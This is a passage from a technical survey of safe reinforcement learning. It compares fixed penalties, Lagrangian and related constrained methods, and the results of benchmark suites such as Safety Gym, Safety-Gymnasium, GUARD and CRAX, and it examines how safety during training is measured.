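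In practice the agent and the multiplier take turns. For a given $\lambda$, the agent trains in the ordinary way on the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. Every so often, the program measures the average cost $\hat{J}_c$ of recent episodes and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. The penalty becomes heavier when the cost is above the limit and lighter when it is below. Moghimi and Ávila Pires use this rule but subtract a small tolerance from the measured excess.

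For the three routes, the right multiplier is 0.2. The fast route then scores $10 - 0.2 \times 15 = 7$ and the slow route $6 + 0.2 \times 5 = 7$, so the agent has no reason to prefer either and can mix them. But a tie gives it no reason to mix them in the right proportion. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.002, the multiplier has reached 0.195, and the agent always switches at once to the route with the higher score:

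| $\lambda$ | Best route | Cost minus limit | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.195 | fast | +15 | +0.030 |
| 0.225 | slow | −5 | −0.010 |
| 0.215 | slow | −5 | −0.010 |
| 0.205 | slow | −5 | −0.010 |
| 0.195 | fast | +15 | +0.030 |

The multiplier repeats in a cycle. Over one cycle the agent takes the fast route once and the slow route three times, so the average cost is exactly 25 and the average return is 7. But no single policy in the cycle is the best one. If training stops in the first row, the agent always takes the fast route at a cost of 40, and if it stops in any of the next three, the agent always takes the slow route and earns 6.

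Real agents don't switch routes at once, and the delay makes the swings larger. Suppose the agent needs four more updates to learn the slow route after the multiplier reaches 0.225, and keeps to the fast one in the meantime. By then the multiplier is at 0.345, where standing still has the highest score. The agent may now learn to stand still, which will keep scoring highest until the multiplier comes back down.

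The multiplier adds up past excesses, as the integral part of an ordinary industrial controller does, and a controller with only an integral part tends to overshoot. Moghimi and Ávila Pires credit Stooke and colleagues with a remedy called PID Lagrangian. It adds a term for the present excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, so the penalty responds sooner and oscillates less.

### The case for a separate cost

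A Lagrangian agent always has a penalty, but with a separate constraint, people choose the limit and the training program sets the penalty's weight. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the test suite, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and let the program raise the fine until the car meets it.

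Ray and colleagues make the fuller case. They start from safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, which engineers normally express as a limit on behaviour rather than a penalty. Their main argument is that no formula turns a safety requirement into the right penalty weight before training. A weight that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. For the three routes, the weight range of 0.2 to 0.3 was easy to calculate because all the returns and costs were known. When they are unknown, the designer has to try weights one by one, and on a real plant every trial with too small a weight would be dangerous.

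They also point out that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing danger further brings no benefit. A cost limit marks that point. A fixed penalty has no such cutoff, so an agent may keep giving up reward for safety that nobody needs. With a penalty weight of 0.4, for example, the robot stands still, even though the slow route's cost of 20 is already below the limit of 25.

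They also argue, less convincingly, that a fixed trade-off does nothing to ensure safety during training, even if it leads to a safe final policy, and that constraints solve this problem. A constraint can require safety during training, but the Lagrangian method doesn't ensure it, because the multiplier that sets the penalty rises only after the measured cost has exceeded the limit.

Critics of this approach object that constraints only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function, which someone still has to write. They argue that a badly written cost function can make an agent as unsafe as a badly written reward. For example, a count of unsafe steps does not measure how severe each one is, and if the designer forgets to include overheating, the constraint will not stop the agent from overheating the turbine.

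Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They conjecture that separate reward and cost functions are easier to learn and reuse, because a rule such as "do not strike a human" applies to every task, while a reward for assembling one product is of little help in assembling another. They don't test this conjecture.

The critics are right that a separate cost cannot reveal a hazard that nobody thought of, but it does prevent errors from adding danger and performance together, such as the one in BurnSim. It is also easier to check, because an engineer can compare the cost with known accidents without considering how much electricity the turbine was producing.

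### When a large penalty is enough

The arguments against penalties assume that the weight is hard to choose. That difficulty would mostly disappear if any sufficiently large penalty worked. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is true for one important kind of safety requirement, that the system must never enter a set of failure states.

Their proof separates recoverable states from those in which failure is already inevitable, like the supercritical states of the turbine. The designer subtracts a penalty $p$ from the reward on failure. Massiani and colleagues show that there is a finite threshold $p^\star$ above which every optimal policy for the penalised reward avoids failure whenever that is possible, and also earns as much as any safe policy can. For systems that move in discrete time steps, the threshold is

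$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}} \left[ R_{\text{lost}}\, \frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right].$$

Here $T_f$ is the longest time failure can take once it is inevitable, and $R_{\text{lost}}$ is the highest reward per step on the way to failure. $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for any action that does not lead to a recoverable state, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for any action that does. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any recoverable state. The part in brackets measures how much the agent can gain by giving up safety for the rewards on the way to failure. The factor in front offsets discounting, which shrinks a penalty several steps in the future.

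This factor can become very large. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, $V_{\min}$ is 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If failure takes at most 5 steps, a penalty of about 10 is certain to be enough. If it can take 20 steps, the formula gives about 82. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable, instead of the failure itself, helps if the designer can recognise that state.

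They also tested how the ordinary reward affects the required penalty, using a simple simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 for reaching the target position at rest, and 0 otherwise, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the target position regardless of its speed, the required penalty was 111, because the satellite could earn rewards in states from which it was bound to crash or drift away. With a reward that discouraged high speed and fuel use, the required penalty was 136, because some safe states had lower values than some states where failure was unavoidable.

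Any penalty above the threshold works in theory, but very large ones can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Designers usually can't calculate that penalty, because the formula requires knowledge of the system that they rarely have.

The proof also requires a system without randomness, bounded rewards, a maximum time to failure, and an agent that finds an optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for neural networks, which most agents in today's benchmarks use. Neural networks can only approximate the values of states, and an error in one state's estimate can affect the estimates for others, so a large penalty for failure may distort the values of perfectly safe states.

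The result applies only where the allowed amount of failure is zero. In the three-route example, a cost limit of 0 permits only standing still, and any weight above 0.3 produces that choice. With a limit of 25, no weight is sure to produce the best policy. Massiani and colleagues show the same problem in a simpler case, where an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe and a risky action and may take some risk. The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every proportion of the two actions is equally good, but the best policy within the limit takes the risky action 10% of the time. The researchers conclude that penalties alone are unsuitable where some risk is allowed.

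Plants have requirements of both kinds. Explosions must be ruled out entirely, and the theory gives some support to using a large penalty for that. Wear, emissions and brief temperature deviations are usually acceptable up to a limit, which a fixed penalty weight cannot express. Real plants also face random disturbances. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over if some controller can avoid failure under every possible disturbance. If none can, they recommend a limit on risk and expect a large penalty to make the policy worse.

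### Experiments with penalties and constraints

In an early comparison from 2021, Brunke and colleagues trained three agents to balance a pole on a simulated cart while keeping the cart within set limits on its track. All three used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The first used PPO alone, the second also received a penalty when the cart came close to breaking the limits, and the third had a safety layer, which corrects a proposed action before the cart carries it out. Each agent trained on more than nine hours of simulated time, with 10 seeds.

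The penalty and the safety layer both reduced violations substantially, and the trained agents balanced the pole as well as plain PPO did. The safety layer led to fewer violations than the penalty and did not slow learning, but it needed careful tuning of a parameter that sets how strongly it reacts near the limit. Brunke and colleagues say that they did not intend to show that one approach is superior. The experiment included no Lagrangian agent, so it compares a penalty with a correction of actions and provides little evidence about penalties versus cost limits. It shows that even a simple penalty can greatly reduce violations on an easy task where the agent receives the penalty before the violation occurs.

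Newer results on harder tasks favour the adjustable weight, at least for safety. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested PPO with a fixed penalty and with a Lagrange multiplier on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, usually with 10 seeds. The Lagrangian version met the cost limit of 25 in 96% of cases but earned low rewards, while the fixed penalty met the limit in 50%. The fixed penalty's success rate fell from 88% on the easiest level to 25% on the hardest, probably because the harder levels contain more hazards, which changes the weight needed to balance reward and cost.

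The evidence separates penalties from constraints less clearly than the arguments do. Massiani and colleagues support their case for penalties with benchmark results from Safety Gym, in which penalty methods did better than an algorithm designed specifically for constraints. The successful methods in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments were Lagrangian. These methods use penalties that adapt to a cost limit, so either side can cite their success as evidence.

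## How do the standard simulation suites compare methods?

Safety Gym set the pattern for most later test suites. Ray and colleagues built it because papers used different tasks and procedures, which made their methods hard to compare. In each task, a simulated robot moves around a cluttered floor, earning a reward for doing a job and incurring a separate cost for touching things it should avoid.

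### Robots, tasks and dangers in Safety Gym

The suite has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels with separate motors and has to coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

Each robot can do one of three tasks. In Goal it must reach a marked spot, in Button it must press the highlighted button among several, and in Push it must move a box to a marked spot. After each success a new target appears, while everything else stays in place. The robot earns points for each target and a shaping bonus for progress towards it.

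Five kinds of object can incur a cost:

- *Hazards* are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should stay out of.
- *Vases* are small blocks that move when the robot touches them.
- *Pillars* are fixed obstacles.
- *Buttons* incur a cost if the robot presses the wrong one.
- *Gremlins* move around, so the robot has to stay out of their path.

Level 0 has no dangers, so researchers can use it to check whether an agent can learn the task at all. The 18 combinations of robot and task at levels 1 and 2 form the safety benchmark.

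| Task | Dangers at level 1 | Dangers at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | hazards | more hazards, vases |
| Button | hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | more hazards and gremlins, wrong buttons |
| Push | hazards | more hazards, pillars |

The cost is 1 for every time step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, regardless of the kind of object or how many the robot touches at once. The program randomises the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe path. The robot's simulated lidar, a distance sensor, has separate readings for each kind of object, so the agent, unlike a robot with an ordinary camera, never has to work out whether the thing ahead is a vase or a goal.

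### Scores and the ranking rule

Ray and colleagues record three numbers for each training run: the average return per episode $J_r$, the average total cost per episode $J_c$, and the cost rate $\rho_c$, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of time steps. Returns on different tasks are not comparable, so before averaging they relate each number to the score of unconstrained PPO on the same task:

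$$\bar{J}_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\ J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}, \qquad \bar{\rho}_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}} .$$

The middle score, called the violation, counts only the cost above the limit $d$. Suppose the limit is 25, PPO has a return of 20 and a cost of 65, and another method has a return of 10 and a cost of 35. The second method then has a normalised return of 10/20, or 0.5, and a violation of 10/40, or 0.25.

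Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the limit below any agent that meets it, regardless of return. If two agents meet the limit after equally long training, one is better only if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. When averaging results over many tasks, they require an average violation of zero, within random variation.

The comparison covers five methods, with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds per task. The first two are PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an older algorithm that strictly caps how much the policy can change in one update. Two more combine PPO and TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The fifth, CPO (constrained policy optimization), extends TRPO by building the cost limit into every update. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. The first three columns of scores are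 averages over all 18 tasks.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Return, Point only | Return, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.436 | 0.688 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.348 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.565 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 1.005 | 0.552 |

PPO-Lagrangian had 24% of PPO's return and 2.6% of its violation, while CPO had 78.4% of the return and 59.3% of the violation. CPO therefore ranks below both Lagrangian methods under the ranking rule, although its return was more than twice as high as theirs. The two Lagrangian methods can't be ranked against each other under this rule, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

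Results for Doggo, the walking robot, show a weakness of this strict rule. PPO-Lagrangian stayed safe with Doggo but had a return of 0.0, so it did not do the task. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk with Doggo, and the constrained methods could learn to drive Point safely, but none of them made Doggo walk safely. CPO earned a return with Doggo, but its violation was 1.065, slightly worse than that of PPO, which had no information about danger.

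### Why CPO's result was a surprise

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented CPO as the first general method to keep a neural network close to satisfying its constraints at every training update. In their experiments, CPO also enforced limits better than Lagrangian-type methods. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) still lists this as one of CPO's main advantages, five years after Safety Gym's results contradicted it.

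A Lagrangian method changes its penalty weight gradually, after it has measured the cost. CPO instead looks at every update for the best new policy that should satisfy the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d \quad \text{and} \quad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta .$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy. The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is how much more return the agent can expect from action $a$ in state $s$ than from the current policy's average choice there, and $A_c$ is the same quantity for cost. $D$ measures how far the new policy departs from the current one. $D$ has to stay small because all the data come from the current policy and provide little information about a very different one.

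The new policy can still break the limit, because the cost condition is only an estimate. Achiam and colleagues prove an upper bound on the cost after an exact update:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. This bound can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it allows a cost of about 140 above the limit. Costs in the bound are discounted, so even a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to only 100, and the guarantee in this example rules out nothing.

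CPO's updates are also inexact in practice. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three sources of error: CPO estimates advantages from a limited sample, replaces the true formulas with simpler approximations, and solves the resulting large system of equations only roughly. An update can therefore break the limit, and CPO then needs extra steps to recover, which do not always work.

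Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to such approximation errors, and infer that their tasks are harder than those used in earlier tests of CPO. They also didn't test exactly the same system, because they left out a learned predictor that added to the cost before a failure occurred. Unfamiliarity with the method can hardly explain the violations, since Achiam was a lead author of both papers. CPO's earlier lead over Lagrangian methods disappeared on the new tasks. A comparison on a single set of tasks can't show whether a method's lead comes from the method or from the tasks.

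### Safety-Gymnasium

Part of Safety Gym's software was no longer maintained after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on supported software and added two robots, more realistic camera images, tasks for several cooperating agents, and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball while some finger joints have to stay within a restricted range. In other new tasks, a robot gets more reward for running faster but has to stay within a speed limit. A companion library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms.

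They compared PPO with eight constrained methods on 20 navigation tasks and 6 speed-limit tasks, again with a limit of 25. PPO exceeded the limit on all 26. Their final scores give these counts for five of the constrained methods:

| Method | Navigation tasks within the limit (of 20) | Speed-limit tasks within the limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 |
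| PID Lagrangian | 9 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 5 |

CPO met every speed limit but failed on most navigation tasks, which partly supports the explanation that Safety Gym's tasks were harder. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because CPO also exceeded the limit on four of the five tasks in which a robot runs in a circle, a kind of task Achiam and colleagues had used in their original experiments.

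Ji and colleagues also found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost varied more during training than CPO's, spending more time both far above the limit and far below it. The PID Lagrangian method, designed to damp such swings, spent less time far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian did, but it finished within the limit on fewer navigation tasks, 9 compared with 14.

A method's score also depends on its implementation. Ji and colleagues compared their code with earlier versions. On a task where a simulated humanoid must stay under a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian reached 0.72 of PPO's return in their version but only 0.07 in OpenAI's, though both versions met the limit. On the Button task with the Point robot, CPO reached 0.12 of PPO's return at 1.61 times the safety limit in their version, and 0.70 at 3.01 times the safety limit in OpenAI's. These gaps are as large as many of the differences between methods.

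### GUARD and safe-control-gym

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) widened the range of robots and dangers. Its eight robots include a drone and two robot arms, and its tasks include chasing moving targets and defending an area against intruders. It also added "ghosts", danger zones that slowly follow the robot. When eight ghosts replaced eight fixed hazards, an unconstrained agent scored worse on safety with every robot tested.

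Zhao and colleagues built all their methods on TRPO, with the same network size and training procedure, so that differences in the results would come from the safety component. They set the target cost to zero, which is stricter than Safety Gym's target of 25. Neither the Lagrangian methods nor CPO and related methods reliably reached zero. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall but lost more reward, particularly with complex robots. CPO and a closely related method kept nearly all of the unconstrained return but were less safe, which Zhao and colleagues note matches the pattern in Safety Gym.

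The best approach depended on the robot. Lagrangian methods learned little with the robot arms. A safety layer, which corrects each proposed action using a simple linear model of the cost, did well with the drone and the three-joint arm. It led to high costs with a four-legged robot, whose movements are too complicated for a linear model.

Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD mainly compare learning agents with one another. An engineer would also want to know whether a learning agent does better than an ordinary controller. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison possible with much simpler systems: a pole balanced on a cart, and a drone that moves either straight up and down or within a vertical plane. The suite gives every controller access to the equations of motion. For the drone that moves straight up and down, the equation is $\ddot{z} = T/m - g$,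 so its upward acceleration is thrust divided by mass, minus gravity. Limits on the system's state and the control inputs apply at every time step, and users can add disturbances such as noise or a wrong mass.

Yuan and colleagues compared learning agents with model predictive control, which many plants already use. This kind of controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, applies only the first step and then plans again. Their learning version starts with a deliberately wrong model and corrects it from data, using a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain the correction is. Before any training, it performed as well as PPO and another standard agent did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less, and needed far fewer examples to reduce violations than PPO with a safety layer. After enough training,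 the learning controller and PPO with a safety layer kept to the limits about equally well on the cart.

Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the saving in data to the rough model that the controller starts with. This matters for industrial plants because their engineers often have such a model. A suite that tests only agents without prior knowledge can show which of them learns most safely, but even that agent may learn much more slowly than a controller that uses what engineers already know.

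### How CRAX's methods enforce a limit

CRAX (June 2026) runs the simulation and the learning on the same graphics processor, which makes it 25 to 180 times faster than Safety-Gymnasium at its fastest. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full comparison, which took two weeks on one processor, would have taken close to a year on the older suite. The speed let them train every agent for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as the Point and Car robots had in Safety Gym.

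The CRAX comparison covers seven constrained methods, with unconstrained PPO as a reference. Five of them penalize cost, using a weight to set the strength of the penalty. The fixed-penalty method keeps this weight constant, while PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and FOCOPS adjust it according to how far the measured cost exceeds the limit. P3O (penalized proximal policy optimization) raises the weight by a fixed percentage at a time while the cost is over the limit. In CRAX, the P3O weight starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% with each increase, so it needs 49 increases to reach 1.

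CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimization) alternates between two kinds of update instead of weighting cost against reward. It updates the policy to raise the reward when the estimated cost is within the limit, and to lower the cost otherwise. Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observed state and penalises the agent once the budget is spent. The agent can therefore learn to act more cautiously with 3 units left than with 20.

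FOCOPS (first order constrained optimization in policy space) was Zhang and colleagues' answer to the errors in CPO. It first calculates an ideal new policy without considering whether the neural network can represent it:

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\, \exp\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

The network then learns to approximate this policy. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the policy changes, and $\lambda$ is the weight on cost (the original paper calls them $\lambda$ and $\nu$, respectively). Suppose the agent chooses between a fast and a slow action with equal probability, and the fast one has advantages of 1 in reward and 3 in cost, while the slow one has −1 and −3. With $\tau = 1$ and no weight on cost, the probability of the fast action rises from 50% to 88%. With a weight of 0.5, it falls to 27%. FOCOPS adjusts this weight just as a Lagrangian method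 does, so it is closer to the Lagrangian approach than its name suggests.

### CRAX's results

CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Some resemble Safety Gym tasks, but Tomilin and colleagues made them harder. In others, a humanoid has to walk under a low ceiling, a robot arm has to reach a target without crossing forbidden areas, or a six-legged robot has to walk with two, three or four of its feet off the ground. In some tasks, the cost grows as the robot goes deeper into a danger zone, rather than being only 0 or 1.

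A method wins a task if it earns the highest reward among the methods whose average cost is below 25. The last column, taken from the detailed results, shows each method's highest average cost across the 24 combinations of task and level.

| Method | Wins | Within the limit | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (unconstrained) | 2 | 12.5% | 1,245 |
| Fixed penalty | 1 | 50% | 418 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 25.3 |
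| PID Lagrangian | 1 | 79% | 26.5 |
| Sauté | 1 | 25% | 481 |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 32.5 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 36.3 |

No method dominated the 24 comparisons. PPO-Lagrangian was safe but won only 2, whereas P3O won 8 and stayed within the cost limit on 71% of the tasks. The fixed penalty met the limit less often than P3O and exceeded it by much more. Its cost reached 418 on the hardest version of the Push task, while P3O's never rose above 29, so the percentages alone would make P3O look less safe than it was.

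The wins also need careful interpretation. On the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS earned a higher reward than PPO-Lagrangian (37.2 against 34.3), but PPO-Lagrangian won because its cost of 24.9 was within the limit and FOCOPS's 25.1 was not. On the hardest walking task for the six-legged robot, P3O won with a reward of 0.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6. Every method that met the limit on that task barely moved the robot, so the win doesn't show whether P3O can train it to walk safely. PPO's two wins came on tasks where the fastest way of walking happened to stay within the limit.

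Unconstrained PPO, which is meant to show how much reward is available if safety doesn't matter, can greatly understate it. On the second level of Goal, PPO earned a reward of 30.0 at a cost of 97, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. A cost limit can't increase the reward available, so PPO must have missed a much better policy. Scores expressed as a fraction of PPO's return, as in Safety Gym, can therefore make a method look better merely because PPO did badly.

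Learning from camera images mostly failed. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO and three constrained methods at the easiest level, using 64-by-64-pixel images instead of the usual sensor readings. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four methods learned anything useful. On the other three, rewards fell and the cost limit became harder to meet. No method learned to push the block when the camera viewed the scene from outside.

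They also tried two ways of preparing agents for the hardest level. Practising on the easier levels first helped on some tasks, such as reaching with the robot arm, but not on Goal. Training an agent without constraints and then adding them worked less well for the robot arm, where every method except FOCOPS ended up over the limit. An agent that has learned to ignore danger may be hard to correct later, a drawback for plans to optimise performance first and add safety afterwards.

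### Where the rankings agree and where they change

Agents trained only for reward are usually unsafe across the suites. PPO exceeded the safety limit on all 26 tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and on 21 of 24 in CRAX. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit more often than any other constrained method in both suites, and Lagrangian methods were also the safest in Safety Gym and GUARD. Their safety usually came with a large loss of reward. Robots with many joints, such as Doggo in Safety Gym and the six-legged robot in CRAX, remain difficult.

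Rankings below the top are much less consistent across suites. TRPO-Lagrangian had the smallest violation in Safety Gym, but in Safety-Gymnasium it met the limit on only 12 of 26 tasks, while CPO met it on 14. CRAX did not include CPO, so its results can't resolve this disagreement between the two older suites.

FOCOPS's ranking changed most clearly between Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX. With a humanoid under a speed limit in Safety-Gymnasium, it earned about the same as PPO-Lagrangian (0.71 and 0.72 of PPO's return). On the easiest version of a similar task in CRAX, FOCOPS earned 228 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,443. In navigation, FOCOPS did better in CRAX, where it was one of the best methods for Goal and Push, than in Safety-Gymnasium, where it exceeded the safety limit on 13 of 20 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues introduced FOCOPS, it did well on walking and running robots, the kind of task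 on which it did worst in CRAX. CPO's ranking had reversed in a similar way seven years earlier.

The physics engine is probably not the main reason. Tomilin and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium on closely matched versions of one task, in which a four-legged robot has a speed limit. Both runs ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost that fluctuated around 25. They did not repeat this check with FOCOPS, so its reversal could come from the code, the settings, the length of training or the tasks themselves.

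The choice of score can also change how methods rank on the same results. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian ranks first by the share of tasks within the cost limit, and P3O ranks first by the number of wins. *SB-TRPO* (2025) proposes a method for hard constraints and compares it with ten others on the most difficult level of Safety-Gymnasium. It reports each method's probability of safety and flags any method below 50%. A method that keeps its average cost just under 25 could do well in CRAX and badly on a test that requires most episodes to be safe.

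## What do the scores say about safety during learning?

The standard suites usually limit cost to 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. If every unsafe step costs 1, an agent can be in danger 2.5% of the time and still count as safe. The length of a step determines how long that is. The four-legged robot in the tests by Tomilin and colleagues acts every 0.05 seconds, so the limit allows it 1.25 seconds of speeding in a 50-second run. In a heating plant whose controller acts every 15 minutes, the same limit would allow more than six hours of unsafe operation in about ten days.

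*SB-TRPO* rejects such limits for catastrophic failures, and its results show how a low average cost can hide unsafe episodes. On the hardest Goal task with the Point robot, the paper's own method had an average cost of 18, which would meet the usual limit. But 32% of its episodes contained a violation, so the average cost of those episodes was about 56.

Average cost and the share of episodes without a violation can rank two methods in opposite orders. On a task in which a car drives in circles, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 18 and the PID Lagrangian method had 27, so only TRPO-Lagrangian would have met a limit of 25. But the PID method finished 91% of its episodes without any violation, compared with 81% for TRPO-Lagrangian. Its unsafe episodes were much worse, with an average cost of about 300 compared with about 95. The costs varied too much between the five seeds to show which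 method is safer.

### Scores for the finished policy

These figures describe agents at the end of training, as do most headline scores in the field. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) compares five algorithms on 16 tasks with simulated robots. It evaluates each policy after training, with random exploration switched off, and ignores violations that occurred during training. It places safe exploration outside its scope. Gronauer argues that policies can train in a simulator, where failure does no harm, and that only the finished policy has to be safe on a real robot. *SB-TRPO* makes the same assumption.

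Judging safety by the final score is reasonable if learning stops before the agent reaches the plant. If the agent continues to learn there, the score does not measure the damage it may do while learning. Switching off exploration for the final test makes the score even less representative of training, because the agent then behaves more predictably than it did while learning.

Tomilin and colleagues also base their main results on the final policy's average scores over 128 episodes. In an appendix, they report violations during training for four of the methods on the easiest level.

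### Six measures of danger during training

Suppose two training runs each last 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Run A has a cost of 20 in every episode. Run B has a cost of 0 in 900 episodes and 150 in each of the other 100.

| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate (total cost divided by time steps) | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Total excess over the limit | 0 | 12,500 |
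| Share of episodes over the limit | 0% | 10% |
| Worst violation (largest excess in one episode) | 0 | 125 |
| Time to return to safety | none needed | 1 to 100 episodes |
| Share of fully safe episodes | 0% | 90% |

Run B has the lower cost rate and far more episodes without an unsafe step, but only run B breaks the limit. Which run is better depends on the kind of harm. If each unsafe step wears down a bearing by the same amount, run B does less damage. If the bearing can cool down after 20 hot steps but fails after 100 in a row, run A may be harmless, while run B could destroy the machine 100 times.

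The cost rate, which Ray and colleagues use in Safety Gym, includes every step of training but ignores the limit. Tomilin and colleagues measure the excess instead. They average it over training and divide by the limit $d$. For $N$ episodes with costs $C_1, \dots, C_N$, this comes to

$$\frac{1}{d\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\ C_n - d).$$

Run A scores 0, and run B scores 0.5 because its average excess was half the limit. The measure adds up the excesses, so 100 episodes at 150 count the same as 500 episodes at 50.

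*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) measures how often an agent is over the limit and how long it takes to return. It counts both in epochs of 20,000 steps, comparing each epoch's average cost with the limit. This averaging can hide violations. If the 100 bad episodes of run B are spread evenly, each epoch of 20 episodes contains two of them and has an average cost of 15, so no epoch is over the limit. If they come in a row, they fill five epochs, all of which are over the limit.

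The researchers also leave out the first 30% of training when they calculate how often violations occur. If run B's bad episodes all fall in that period, its score is again 0%. Leaving out this period may suit a study of whether a trained agent keeps swinging back over the limit, which is the problem their method addresses. But it is a poor choice for judging exploration on a real plant, because the agent has learned least about danger in this period.

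### What these measures reveal

The methods in CRAX look different during training than in the final results. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it also exceeded the cost limit by the most on every task except Circle. When it trained a humanoid to walk under a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the cost limit. The PID Lagrangian method is meant to reduce such excesses during training, and it exceeded the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either of them did so. This difference is barely visible in the final costs.

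On the humanoid speed task, every method finished within the limit, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout training, and it barely learned to walk. An agent that stands still can get a perfect score on any of the six measures, so they mean little without the reward. On two other tasks, no method ever exceeded the limit, because even an agent trained without constraints finished within it. Those tasks therefore don't measure how well a method avoids danger.

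Methods with similar final scores can also differ in how long they take to recover after exceeding the cost limit. On a Goal task with the Point robot, Belouadah and colleagues' method finished with a return of 23.8 and PPO-Lagrangian with 21.8, both within the limit. Their method took 3.1 epochs on average to get back within the limit after exceeding it, PPO-Lagrangian took 7.1, and FOCOPS took 21.5. For a machine that acts once a second, these times would be about 17 hours, 40 hours and 5 days. A short recovery time is not enough to show that a method is safe, because an agent that constantly crossed the limit and came straight back would also have one.

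### Why an agent that starts with nothing has to meet danger

Suppose two turbines behave identically at every fuel level up to 0.80, but at 0.85 one runs smoothly and the other breaks. An agent that has never gone above 0.80 has the same data from both, so it can't treat them differently except by chance. If it tries 0.85 on both, it breaks one, and if it doesn't, it never learns that the other can safely produce more power. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the data don't show which turbine will break. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore calls safe exploration generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, since nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the system.

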